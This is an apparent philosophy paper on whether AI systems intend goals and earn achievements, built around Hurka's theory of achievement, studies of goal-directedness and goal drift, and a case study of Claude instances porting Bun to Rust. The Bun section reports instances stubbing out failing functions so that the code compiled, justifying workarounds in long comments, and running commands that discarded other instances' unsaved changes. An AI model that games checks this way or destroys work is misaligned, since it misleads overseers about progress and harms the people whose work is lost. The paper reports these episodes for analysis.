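A neutral sentence changed the model's favourite move only 9.6% of the time. Editing the network's activations had much less effect. When the researchers added a pattern associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as for a random pattern. Replacing everything the network stored over the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in at most 20.8% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that other edits might do better, but in this model the words seem to play a large part in forming the decision. This helps Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account, which requires the sentences to help cause the decision.

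It is less good news for competence. In a further experiment, the researchers combined the grid from one decision with reasoning that the model had written about another. When forced to choose, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that grid. Hurka requires an agent to choose a means because of its chance of success. Here the model chose a direction largely because the text favoured it, though the text was about a different situation. (It had no opportunity to notice the mismatch, and a driver who must turn at once will also follow directions meant for another junction.)

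The researchers also compared what the model chose with what it believed. They trained probes to read its beliefs about the grid from its activations, and they inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value it loses by its actual move, given those beliefs:

$$R=\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[g(s_a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[g(s_{a^*})\right],$$

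where $q$ is the distribution over situations that the probes decoded, $s_a$ is the position that move $a$ leads to from $s$, $g$ is the inferred value and $a^*$ is the move it made. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning seems to have brought its actions closer to its beliefs and values, even though the probes could read its position less accurately afterwards. These figures depend on a rather poor estimate of its values, which predicted only 45.2% of its moves in new situations after reasoning, where guessing would get 25%.

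In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction. Someone who moves right in order to reach a goal should stop when she learns that the way is blocked, so by Anscombe's test the model was not making those moves in order to reach the goal. Its preferred move also changed 682 times in one set of tests, but the accuracy of its answers about the current state of the grid changed in only 14 of those cases, so the changes had little to do with correcting mistakes about the grid. Okcu and colleagues say that words like "belief" and "commitment" are labels for what they measured, not evidence of intentionality.

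A model can plan without writing the plan down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote one ending in "green". So the model represented an ending and chose the earlier words to reach it. This comes close to the stronger reading of Hurka's first condition, though the goal was one word and lasted for one line.

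### Effort and persistence

If an agent intends to do something, we would expect it to use its abilities and not to drift away from the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models use the abilities they have. They object that earlier measures mostly reward good performance, which says more about what a system can do than about how hard it tries. Their score compares the model's average result with the result it could get by using its abilities fully:

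$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the model's result, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\pi_c^*}$ is the best result possible for a system with the model's level of ability, which is estimated by testing each skill alone.

In one of their tasks, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If there are five blocks, the tallest two make one of 17.5 cm on average. Suppose a model's measurements are accurate enough for it to average 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is $(16.5-15)/(17-15)=0.75$.

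Most of the eight models tested, all from early 2025 or before, did not use their abilities fully. Every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once. A single measurement of a 9 cm block is typically off by 0.9 cm, while the average of nine measurements is typically off by only 0.3 cm. The model had identified a more accurate method and did not use it, so in Hurka's terms it was not fully competent. On the two-block tower task, encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

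People cut corners on things they fully intend to do, so laziness doesn't rule out intention. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring carefully. Low scores are therefore stronger evidence that these models lack competence than that they lack the goal. The stronger models that have since replaced them may try harder.

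The researchers also tested persistence. In one task, the model had to plan two towers of nearly equal height and then build them. The software replaced one action in five with a random one and inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage a fifth of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high.

These jobs took at most about a hundred steps. Over longer runs, agents can start to pursue something other than what they were asked to do, which researchers call goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving agents an explicit goal and then exposing them to pressure towards a competing one. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional scaffolding, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some extent, and drift correlated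 with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the earlier text. An agent that keeps doing something because it has been doing it is acting from habit, like a rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants.

Even perfect adherence would not show that the model had kept its goal, because it reads the instruction again at every step.

### Eleven days of porting Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript and building software with it. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how he used Claude to port all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so he is not a neutral source. But he describes the mistakes made during the port in detail, and they are the best evidence of who held which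 goal.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are programs that start many instances of Claude (copies of the model, each running with its own text) and give each one a piece of work. Up to 64 instances worked at once. In a typical loop, one instance wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth corrected it. The goals form several levels.

| Goal | Who set it | What kept it in place |
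|---|---|---|
| Make Bun crash less and leak less memory | Sumner | Sumner |
| Port all of Bun to Rust without changing what it does | Sumner | Sumner, two written guides and the test suite |
| Finish a stage, such as getting all the code to compile | Sumner, with Claude writing the workflow | The workflow |
| Port one file or fix one failing test | The workflow | One instance, while it worked on the item |
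| Write a particular function in a particular way | The instance, following the guides | The same instance |

Sumner made the two decisions he considered big: to port everything at once, and to do a mechanical translation that would look like the original. He also says he was sleeping badly because of Bun's crashes, so the goal at the top was clearly his. Claude also contributed above the bottom levels. It wrote the workflows and, after three hours of discussion, a guide to turning Zig into Rust for every instance to follow.

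Sumner says that the Claude that writes code wants the code to be accepted, while the Claude that reviews it wants to find problems. Taken literally, this means that copies of one model wanted opposite things because their instructions differed. The parameters they share could not have held both goals, so any such want belongs to an instance and its text.

If an instance translated a file, did it do so in order to port Bun? One incident suggests that some instances did not connect the task to the larger goal. When Sumner asked for all the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but don't do the work. The code compiled, but the stubs defeated the purpose of the stage. If the instances had been compiling the code in order to port Bun, they should have counted it against a stub that it ports nothing. Claude had also begun to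 write suspiciously long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject code that needed such a comment, and a few hours later the problem had gone. He had seen that the instances were pursuing the smaller goal in a way that no longer served the larger one, and he corrected this by changing an instruction.

Human programmers also use stubs that they intend to replace later, so stubs alone don't prove much. But in the Rust code for storing file names, an instance set a constant to 64 when it should have been 2,048, with a comment saying that this was a stand-in until a later phase supplied the right value. The later phase didn't. This lowered the limit on stored names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which real projects reached. Sumner's team fixed it as one of 19 known regressions. On Bratman's theory, an intention should lead an agent to carry out the remaining steps.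 Here the comment recorded a plan, but nothing passed it on to whoever was working on the next phase.

The instances also needed a person to coordinate them. Two minutes after the workflow started on all the files, one instance ran a command that set aside all the instances' unsaved changes, and another ran one that discarded them. Sumner had Claude add a rule to the workflow forbidding these commands.

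Hurka's simplest measure, on which a goal is worth 1 plus the number of goals beneath it, lets us estimate how much depends on which goals the model held. If we count only the translation of Bun's 1,448 Zig files and ignore the steps within each file, each file is worth 1, translating all of them is worth 1,449, porting Bun is worth 1,450, and making it more reliable is worth 1,451. The total is 5,798, of which the top three goals make up 4,350. If the instances intended only to translate their own files, the model's goals are worth 1,448 at most, and no single instance held more than a small fraction of those. An instance that held the goal of porting Bun, and kept it while others did the work, could be credited with far more. The most likely candidate is the session of Claude that wrote and adjusted the workflows, but Sumner was watching and correcting it for most of the 11 days.

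### What long tasks show

Sumner estimates that the port would have taken about a year for three engineers who knew the code. Evaluators such as the research organization METR often summarize what a model can do by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The Bun port is an extreme case, and an engineer supervised it throughout, but it shows why people find long tasks persuasive evidence of intention. A person would have to intend to finish a year-long project to keep it on course.

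What keeps an AI system on course may be outside the model. If a model translates each of 1,448 files correctly with a probability of 0.999, and the errors are independent, the chance that it gets them all right is $0.999^{1448}$, or about 23%. If a compiler and a test suite then catch 95% of the errors and the model repairs them, the chance rises to about 93%, though the model is the same. Bun's test suite made more than a million checks on each operating system, and it checked for the same intended behavior throughout. A better checker can therefore let a system complete longer tasks without giving the model a longer-lasting goal.

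Long tasks show competence in the ordinary sense. The instances read unfamiliar errors, worked out their causes and repaired them, and in two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. It is hard to explain this without saying that an instance working on a failing test was trying to make it pass, and chose its changes because they were likely to do so. Several of the theories of intention would support this description. But the length of the task can't show whether anything in the system intended to finish the port, as opposed to the item in front of it.

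Three experiments could distinguish the two. Researchers could tell an instance that is halfway through a file that the project no longer needs that file, and see whether it stops. They could remove the statement of the larger goal from later instructions and see whether the agent still rejects a shortcut, such as a stub, that would defeat that goal. They could also reorder the agent's plan so that it makes no sense and see whether the agent objects. An agent that passed all three tests would be treating its steps as means of completing the port. Sumner was trying to ship a program, and because he spent three hours on the guides and made corrections afterwards, he didn't need to know whether the agent would pass.

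## If the goal comes from a user, can the achievement be the system's?

An agent could treat every step as a means to finishing its job and still be working for someone else's end. Suppose the assistant organizing the party books a venue because the party needs one, finds a new caterer when the first cancels, and would stop if the user called the party off. A critic could say that it has still achieved nothing, because it has no end of its own, only a disposition to serve whoever gives it instructions. It would have worked just as skilfully for another user who asked it to persuade the same guests to stay at home. On this view, the instruction is like a thermostat setting, which someone else chooses and can change at any time. The achievement is the user's, because she wanted the party and chose a good means of getting it, and the assistant was only her instrument.

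The critic objects only that the goal belongs to someone else. They can grant that the assistant is competent, and even that a represented goal guides its actions.

### People who work for other people's goals

People also pursue goals that others set. Michelangelo painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel because Pope Julius II commissioned it, but painting it was Michelangelo's achievement. The pope achieved something different, getting it painted. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge until noon can achieve that, even though the order is part of a general's plan.

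Hurka's conditions include no requirement about where a goal comes from, and his measures are formal, so an outside source does not by itself lower a goal's score. He even finds value in some goals that people take over from others, such as continuing a tradition that earlier people established and keeping it available for those who follow. He also finds added value in cooperative activities, where someone intends her work partly as a contribution to what a larger group is doing together. He thinks the value may be greater if she tries to affect how the others act, and succeeds, than if she only adds her work to theirs.

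However, someone can do an assigned task without adopting the goal behind it. Hurka's assembly-line worker makes his movements to earn his day's pay, while the worker beside him, who has the same task, may care about making sound cars. Only the second worker shares their employer's goal. The critic therefore has to show that an assistant cannot *adopt* a goal that a user assigns to it.

### Goals that last as long as a game

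The critic might reply that painters and soldiers commit themselves to a goal, whereas an assistant takes up whatever goal it receives and drops it when the job ends. But people also take up and drop goals when they play games. In *Games and the art of agency*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes achievement play, in which someone wants to win or wants what winning brings, from striving play, in which someone takes on an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle.

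Nguyen's own example is racquetball, which he and his wife took up for their health and enjoyment. During a game he tried wholeheartedly to win. But if a professional had offered free lessons to him alone, he could sensibly have refused, because the lessons would have made their games unbalanced. A player who cared most about winning would have accepted. Nguyen also describes a party game called Bag On Your Head, in which people with paper bags over their heads stumble around trying to pull off one another's bags. The best part is watching the last player, who has won and doesn't know it, and this is funny only if she was really trying to win.

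Some games assign a goal in as much detail as the text that sets up a language-model agent. In *Sign*, a role-playing game about deaf children in Nicaragua who invented a sign language, each player receives a backstory and a truth the character needs to tell someone. Players may communicate only through signs they invent during the game. Nguyen, whose character wanted to run away from home, became absorbed in trying to express fear, isolation and flight. The Smallville character's goal of giving a party came from a similar text.

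So a person can sincerely pursue a goal that is arbitrary, temporary and assigned by someone else. In explaining why such play is valuable, Nguyen emphasizes the player's aesthetic experience of her own activity. Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, thinks difficult achievement explains more of the value. But he does not suggest that a goal is too short-lived for an achievement if the player drops it when the game ends.

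Hurka thinks Nguyen's account leaves out pressure. Holing a five-foot putt to win the Open Championship is harder than holing it on the practice green, and most people feel that kind of pressure only when they care about winning for reasons that outlast the game. An assistant presumably has nothing at stake after the party. If so, its work lacks one source of difficulty, which might make an achievement smaller but would not rule one out.

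Nguyen describes a player as setting up a temporary agency inside her larger one. The larger agent decided to play, can decide to stop, and has other concerns, such as whether her spouse is having fun. It is unclear whether an assistant has a larger agency of this kind.

### Reasons, refusal and competing ends

A person who takes on someone else's goal usually has a reason for doing so. The worker wants his pay, the soldier may feel a duty, and the racquetball player wants exercise. The obvious explanation for why the assistant is arranging a party is that the user told it to. A request can be a good reason for a person, as when someone runs an errand because a friend asked her to. Whether it is the assistant's reason depends on whether helping its user is one of the assistant's ends or it only follows the words it receives.

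We could test this with an instruction that doesn't serve the user's interests. Suppose she asks for the party to be on the 14th, but her calendar shows that half the guests will be at a conference that day. An assistant that only follows instructions would book the 14th, while one that wanted to help her would mention the clash. It might have learned to always ask questions, so we should also check that it stays silent about clashes that don't matter. If it passed both tests, we could reasonably say that its disposition to serve is an end and that arranging the party is a means to it. It would then be more like Nguyen's professional poker player, who wants to win because winning brings money, than like his striving player. A striving player who plays racquetball for exercise gets it even if he loses, but the user gains nothing if the assistant tries and fails.

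The assistant would acquire its goal of serving users through training. People also acquire many of their goals from parents and teachers, which is a reason to doubt the objection that the assistant's goal belongs to its developers instead.

The power to refuse matters less for achievement than it seems. Hurka (2024) says in his third Uehiro lecture that a state could in principle try to force people into achievement, for example by penalizing those who fail to complete difficult activities. He opposes this because adults may have a right to choose their own lives, and because fear of punishment could replace the better motive of pursuing good things for their own sake. He does not deny that what people accomplished under threat would be an achievement. If a conscript cannot refuse an order to hold a bridge, holding it may still be his achievement.

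Hurka does suggest one way in which working for oneself could be better. He proposes, as a possible addition to his account, that achieving goals *in your own life* has special value, especially the large goals that organize that life. He admits that this departs a little from a purely formal measure. The retirement party belongs to the lives of the user and her colleague, so arranging it would not have this extra value for the assistant. But it would not have it for a human party planner either, and we still think she achieves something when she arranges a party well.

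Having other ends matters more, at least on the stronger reading of Hurka's first condition, which requires an agent to settle on its goal. AlphaGo had nothing to settle because winning was its only end. The assistant is closer to meeting this condition because it has several ends. The party has to fit a budget, the guests' allergies and perhaps a rule against sharing people's addresses. If the assistant turns down a beautiful venue because booking it would leave it unable to feed everyone, it is making its choices fit together as Bratman's theory requires. However, most of these ends also come from the user and may last no longer than the job. They could support a commitment to the party during the job, but they would not give the assistant a reason of its own to care about parties.

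### Booking the venue and honouring the colleague

The question "Does the assistant intend its goal?" covers both the subgoals the assistant forms while carrying out an instruction and the final goal the user had in mind. Suppose the user wants a party so that her colleague will feel valued when he leaves. The assistant may intend the subgoal of getting the food ordered without intending the final goal of making him feel valued. The table scores the whole structure of goals on Hurka's simplest measure.

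| Goals | Number | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps, such as comparing venues or asking guests what they can't eat | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Book a venue, get the guests there, provide food (two steps under each) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Hold the party | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Make the colleague feel valued | 1 | 11 | 11 |

If one person intended and achieved everything in the table, her total would be 36.

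We can find out how far up the structure the assistant's intentions go by changing the circumstances. If the caterer cancels and the assistant finds another, it seems to intend to provide food. Suppose the colleague then writes that he will be in hospital on the chosen date. An assistant that intends only to book a venue, assemble the guests and provide food could carry on, since all three are still possible. An assistant that intends to hold his retirement party would try to move the date. Now suppose he writes that he hates parties and would much prefer lunch with three old friends. An assistant whose highest goal is the party might try to talk him round, while one that shares the user's final goal would tell her what he said and suggest the lunch. (It can leave the decision to her, as a good employee would, without giving up the goal.)

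If the system intends only the three arrangements, its achievements are worth 15. If it also intends the party, they are worth 25, and if it also intends to make the colleague feel valued, they are worth 36.

Hurka claims that lower goals keep their value when an agent fails at its top goal. These totals depend on extending that claim to an agent that has no top goal. The same reasoning seems to apply, because each goal's score depends only on the goals beneath it. A soldier who holds a bridge until noon has achieved something even if the general's campaign collapses, and his achievement seems no smaller if nobody told him what the campaign was for.

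Hurka says of the parallel structures of knowledge that we could equally well assign the added value to the lower items, though he finds it more intuitive to assign it to the higher ones. If we assigned it to the lower items for achievement, each small step in the table would be worth 4 units, one for itself and one for each of the three goals it serves, and the whole would still be worth 36. An assistant that did not intend to make the colleague feel valued would then lose one unit from every lower goal as well as the single unit for the top goal, so its total would again be 25. Where we put the added value therefore affects whether the lower goals keep all their value, but not the total.

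The user, however, doesn't automatically receive the 11 units for the top goal. Hurka's measure counts the goals that an agent achieves as means to another. If she writes one well-judged instruction and leaves everything else to the assistant, she achieves a chain of three goals: giving the instruction, holding the party and making her colleague feel valued. These are worth 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units. Hurka recognizes that a person can realize a very extended goal by a simple act, such as casting a vote in Parliament, and that the goal's relative generality may then be low. If the user instead plans all the arrangements and delegates them one at a time, booking the venue is also one of her goals, which she achieves by asking the assistant to do it. Sumner's guides and corrections for the Bun port gave him a similar claim to much of that project's structure.

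### Is there a fixed amount of credit?

The critic's argument assumed that if the user achieved the party, the assistant did not. Hurka's condition for credit is that the agent's competence help explain the success, and more than one agent can meet that condition for the same success. In one case he discusses, a midfielder makes a blind pass to where he expects his striker to be, and the striker scores from it. Hurka calls the result a joint achievement and adds that, if we can speak of group agents, the two players, or perhaps the whole team, did it together.

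Achievements by whole communities work in the same way. In his third lecture, Hurka discusses Thomas Nagel's idea that it matters that *someone* has proved Fermat's Last Theorem or walked on the moon. When Neil Armstrong stepped onto the moon, humanity had done it too, and he lost nothing by sharing the achievement. Hurka gives this value some weight, but less than the concern that everyone should lead a good life.

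Some kinds of credit are exclusive. Humanity can achieve a first moon landing only once, and only one player can be the best at Go. But Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, argues that being the best adds little to an achievement, and that most of the value lies in how well people play. If the universe had only five Go players and none had any talent, one of them would be the greatest ever, but that would hardly be worth anything.

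Karlan discusses this because Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, saying that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan answers that being the fastest human sprinter is still just as much of an achievement even though a fighter jet can outpace Usain Bolt. He also doubts that AlphaGo achieves anything, partly because neither learning Go nor playing it was difficult for the program in any obvious sense. This reason is weak on Hurka's account, where difficulty isn't a matter of effort. It also fits badly with Karlan's own later example of a violinist who comes into existence seconds before a concert and plays a very hard concerto perfectly. Karlan thinks this violinist has achieved something. His other reason for doubting AlphaGo's achievement is that it probably lacks the beliefs and desires it would need to act on reasons. That reason depends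 on how particular systems work, and it is weaker for an assistant that changes its plans when it learns something new.

Even when credit is shared, some of those involved may receive none. The developers intended to build a system that could organize events, but they had never heard of this party, so on Navarro's rule that achievements cannot go beyond what an agent intends, the party is not their achievement. The user could also lose her claim. Suppose she believes the guests came because the assistant wrote a warm invitation, when it had falsely told them all that the company's director expected them to attend. Like the archer, she was wrong about how her means would work, so on Hurka's account the full turnout is not her achievement.

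### What automation leaves for people to achieve

Even if credit is not a fixed sum, people can lose a great deal when a machine does the work. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation opens an "achievement gap" in the workplace. As Karlan reports their argument, workers have often taken part in complex and difficult activities that produce something significant, such as building a car on an assembly line. Automation leaves many of them maintaining machines and following orders, which Danaher and Nyholm do not count as an achievement. Hurka has a lower opinion of repetitive assembly-line work, so he might think the loss from automating it is smaller than they suppose. The loss would be greater when a machine takes over varied work that people had planned themselves. Karlan notes that keeping a machine running well might itself be an achievement, but he thinks the spread of pointless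 jobs makes this reply rather theoretical.

Karlan separates two versions of the worry about AI and human achievement. The first is that AI makes difficult things too easy to be achievements. This does not persuade him, because people whose skills are not yet near the human limit can use the technology to attempt harder things. Chess engines have beaten every human for more than twenty years, yet the game has become more popular and grandmasters have learned new openings from the engines. The second version, that people stop doing the valuable activity at all, worries him more. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, does a job that used to take biologists great skill and ingenuity. Someone could still learn to do it by hand, but universities paid for that expertise because it was useful. Karlan also expects unequal access to the new tools, so that people who already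 have the resources to achieve difficult things gain the most.

On the simplest measure, the user's achievements would have been worth 36 if she had arranged the whole party herself, but they are worth 6 if she gives one instruction to an assistant. She loses these 30 units whether the assistant intends every step or is only an instrument. For a perfectionist who adds up everyone's achievements, however, the total is 31 if the assistant intends the party and everything beneath it, and 6 if it intends nothing.

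## Could a system meet the conditions and its success still lack value?

Adding the assistant's 25 units to the user's 6 to get 31 assumes that a unit is worth the same whoever earns it. A critic could accept that the assistant intended to hold the party, chose good means and succeeded, and still deny that its success made the world any better. The critic might say that the work took no effort, that the party meant nothing to the assistant, or that achievement is good only in a human life. None of these objections requires denying that the assistant pursued a goal, although the claim that the party meant nothing to it could also be a reason to deny that it did.

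### Effort and the will

Gwen Bradford's 2015 book *Achievement* gives the most developed account of achievement in terms of effort. She argues that an achievement consists of a difficult activity and the product it competently causes. In *Failure*, she says that climbing Mount Everest is an achievement but riding to the top in a helicopter is not. An activity is difficult for someone if it takes enough effort from them, so tying a shoelace can be an achievement for a person who has to do it with one hand. Von Kriegstein (2016) explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford* that Bradford counts only effort above a certain intensity. Otherwise, minimal effort over a very long time could make an activity harder than an hour of intense struggle.

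*Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018) describes Bradford's argument that effort adds value. In Bradford's example, Smith and Jones write equally good novels. Smith has the usual mixture of good and bad days, while Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog and finds the writing agonizing. Bradford judges Jones's achievement to be greater and, since the novels are equally good, concludes that the difficulty is the reason.

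Bradford explains the value of difficulty through a form of perfectionism that values the exercise of fundamental human capacities. Competence exercises rationality, and effort exercises the will. In her view, doing something difficult is itself an excellent exercise of the will. She argues that when one process exercises both capacities, the two exercises form an organic unity, which has additional value.

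*Artificial achievements* observes that systems like AlphaGo often succeed through novel and insightful processes that even their designers can't follow. It counts AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol as an achievement on Bradford's account, but one that may lack value, because she traces the value of achievements to distinctively human capacities.

On Bradford's account, it is hard to claim both that AlphaGo's win was an achievement and that it lacked the value that effort gives. If effort is an exercise of the will, and winning was difficult for AlphaGo, then AlphaGo exercised a will, and its achievement could lack that value only because the will was not human. If AlphaGo has no will, winning was not difficult for it, and by Bradford's definition it achieved nothing. So her account allows a worthless achievement by a machine only if it matters that the achiever is human, which is separate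 from her claim about effort.

Bradford does allow a looser sense of "achievement". In her example, which von Kriegstein discusses in *On Being Difficult* (2019), the violinist Jascha Heifetz effortlessly plays Paganini's complex caprices. Bradford says this is not an achievement *for Heifetz*, but we can still call it an achievement because it would be difficult for other talented violinists. We could similarly call AlphaGo's win an achievement relative to human players, even if AlphaGo made no effort. Von Kriegstein objects that Heifetz gave the performance, so if it is an achievement at all, it must be his. The same objection applies to AlphaGo, since no human player chose its moves.

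It is unclear what effort would be in a program. A program can do more or less computation before it moves, but it does not have to force itself to do more. Von Kriegstein points out that Bradford leaves effort undefined and sometimes writes as if it always involved overcoming inner resistance. He asks what she would say about people so absorbed in an activity that they work enormously hard without forcing themselves. If they are exerting effort, effort may only mean using a large share of one's abilities. Some language models seem to vary in how much of their ability they use. For example, encouragement improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's tower-building. That might be a rudimentary kind of effort, but it falls far short of the effort Jones makes to finish his novel.

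Even if AlphaGo meets Bradford's conditions, it may not meet Hurka's, because Bradford does not require a goal. In her partly fictional example, Alexander Graham Bell sets out to make a hearing aid and ends up with the telephone. She thinks such inventions can be achievements even when it would be artificial to call the outcome a goal. Her competence condition still requires the agent to understand what it is doing, but AlphaGo could satisfy her account without having intended to win. Hurka would not count an unintended victory as an achievement.

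### The effortless violinist

Hurka's account measures difficulty by the complexity of the agent's goals, so if AlphaGo did intend to win, its lack of effort would not count against it. Hurka thinks Bradford's example of a violinist who now plays with little effort supports this measure over effort, because the performance is surely a valuable achievement. Bradford can find value in the violinist's years of hard training, but her view gives him little reason to use his skill once he has it. On her view, he would do better to give up the violin, struggle to learn something else, and then give that up too.

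Hurka adds that skill lets us do the same things with less effort or more complex things with the same effort. On Bradford's view neither makes what we do more valuable, so we would have no reason to get better at anything. But serious musicians, chess players and golfers all want to improve. Hurka does not deny that a disabled person's struggle to tie a shoelace has value, but he claims that complexity also has value, which an account based on effort misses. So if effort and complexity both have value, a person who struggles to arrange a party may gain something that an assistant does not.

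Hirji agrees about the violinist and argues that his ease is part of the achievement, because it shows how far he has developed his musical ability. She also adapts a case from Virginia Woolf about William and Judith, equally talented siblings in Elizabethan England. William gets an education and the freedom to write, and he produces masterpieces, while Judith gets chores and a forced marriage, and writes a few middling sonnets. If she had to try harder than William did, then on Bradford's account her achievement has more essential value than his, and more than it would have had if she had been free to write well. Hirji finds this counterintuitive, since Judith never fully develops her creative ability.

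Hirji proposes that an achievement is a process that competently causes a product and tests the limits of one of the agent's perfectionist capacities. Her provisional list of these capacities includes practical and theoretical rationality, creativity, physical ability and perhaps the will. She allows that the agent may have to engage in the activity intentionally, but she does not think the agent's goal sets the standard for its achievement. On this view, William must have meant to write poetry, though he need not have meant to write a masterpiece. The table compares her account with Bradford's and Hurka's.

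| Case | Bradford: effort | Hurka: complexity | Hirji: limits of a capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heifetz plays the caprices with ease | Not an achievement for him | A valuable achievement | A valuable achievement, partly because of the ease |
| Someone who has just lost a hand ties a shoelace | An achievement | A very small one, apart from any value in the effort | Possibly an achievement |
| A Go program beats a champion | Only if it exerts effort | If it intends to win and is competent | If playing tests a capacity on the list |

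AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee, so he probably tested its limits. A modern chess engine that beats a human champion is far from its limits, and on Hirji's account its wins would be worth less as the engine improved. On Hurka's account, they would keep their value if its goals had the same structure.

Von Kriegstein suggests instead that an activity is difficult if an average adult would probably fail at it. This explains why Lionel Messi does more difficult things on a soccer pitch than an amateur who tries just as hard. But it would also make multiplying two four-digit numbers in a fraction of a second extremely difficult, and a pocket calculator can do that. The calculator has achieved nothing, because it does not pursue a goal. We can use difficulty to measure how much an achievement is worth only after we have established that something is pursuing a goal.

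Hurka's simplest measure also implausibly adds value to Judith's sonnet for each obstacle she overcomes, since goals like finding an hour away from her chores are means to writing it. Suppose the party assistant orders the food in two steps. The order and its two steps are worth 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. If a badly designed website makes the order take twelve steps, the total is 12 + 13 = 25, though the guests eat the same food. Hurka can reply that similar steps add little value. He also sees value in elegance, as when someone finds words that are both precise and kind, but he isn't certain how to combine this with the value of complexity. Until he does, the number of steps an agent takes is poor evidence of how much its work is worth.

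### Must the goal matter to the one who pursues it?

When a person intends to win, she usually hopes to win, worries that she won't, and is pleased or disappointed by the result. According to a common objection, a system without experiences has only a *functional* intention. Its state selects moves, rules out alternatives and ends when the game does, but the result doesn't matter to the system. A critic might compare this state to a simulated storm, which reproduces a storm's movement without making anything wet.

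Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever state has the right causes and effects. They would compare the system's intention to an artificial heart, which really does pump blood. This reply is more convincing for intentions than for pains, because how a pain feels seems to be most of what a pain is, whereas Bratman describes intentions by what they do, such as settling a question and leading the agent to look for means. The objection would be stronger if desire required a disposition to take pleasure, because a system without pleasure would then have no intentions of the kind Davidson first described. This version of the objection denies that the system pursues a goal in Hurka's sense.

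Hurka doesn't seem to require conscious reasoning for competence, and Bradford says practical reasoning need not be explicit. Someone who gets up and takes a shower has an end in doing so, although she doesn't state it to herself. But both philosophers are describing people, who are conscious even when they aren't thinking about their ends. Their remarks don't settle whether the achievements of something that never has experiences have value.

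A second version of the objection accepts that the system intends its goal but denies that its success has value, because the system doesn't care. Neither Hurka nor Bradford makes caring a condition. Bradford thinks an achievement can be valuable even for someone who doesn't desire it, though she says this is controversial. A surgeon who became a doctor only because her parents insisted might perform a difficult operation perfectly and feel nothing about it. She has surely achieved something, so an achiever need not care about a particular achievement. But the surgeon cares about other things, so her case doesn't show that an achiever could be unable to care about anything.

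An agent's failures are a better test of whether its successes have value. Bradford argues that many of our ends have the form of doing one thing *rather than* another, and that failure is bad in itself when the outcome we were trying to avoid happens. An elite runner who aims to place in a marathon rather than do any worse fails if she finishes seventh. If a tornado stops the race, she neither succeeds nor fails. Suppose engineers run an agent on the same task a hundred times and keep the best attempt. If the agent had an end of this form, Bradford's theory would seem to imply that every failed attempt was bad in itself. Hardly anyone believes this, which suggests that most people don't think the agent's successes are good in themselves either. Hurka would avoid the conclusion that every failed attempt was bad in itself, because he gives competent failure some positive value.

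But this creates a different problem for him. If each win by a Go program is worth the 201 units of the earlier example, a data centre that plays a million winning games overnight produces 201 million units. Hurka faces a similar problem about knowledge, since a person who knows one fact also knows endless trivial variations on it. He suggests sorting truths into kinds, so that the value of learning more truths of the same kind falls rapidly towards zero. A similar rule for achievements would limit the value one program could produce by winning repeatedly. It would not obviously apply to a million copies if each copy is a separate achiever, because we don't discount one person's achievement when a stranger has done something similar.

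The critic can't answer Hurka by saying that winning is not good *for* the program. As von Kriegstein's *Perfection and Success* points out, Hurka has repeatedly argued against using the concepts of well-being and "good for". He asks whether the world is better because something in it achieves its goals. He gives thermometers little or no value because they are reliable but not rational, not because they have no experiences. So a critic who thinks a world of unconscious achievers would be worthless, as *AI Successors Worth Creating?* suggests it might be, needs a reason that Hurka has not given.

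Hurka (2019) considers a similar worry about human lives, that if a theory simply adds up different goods, an impressive enough achievement could make up for the absence of pleasure. An unconscious system would be the extreme case, since it could have enormous achievements and no pleasure. Hybrid theories avoid this result because they count an objective good only if the person who has it also enjoys it or cares about it.

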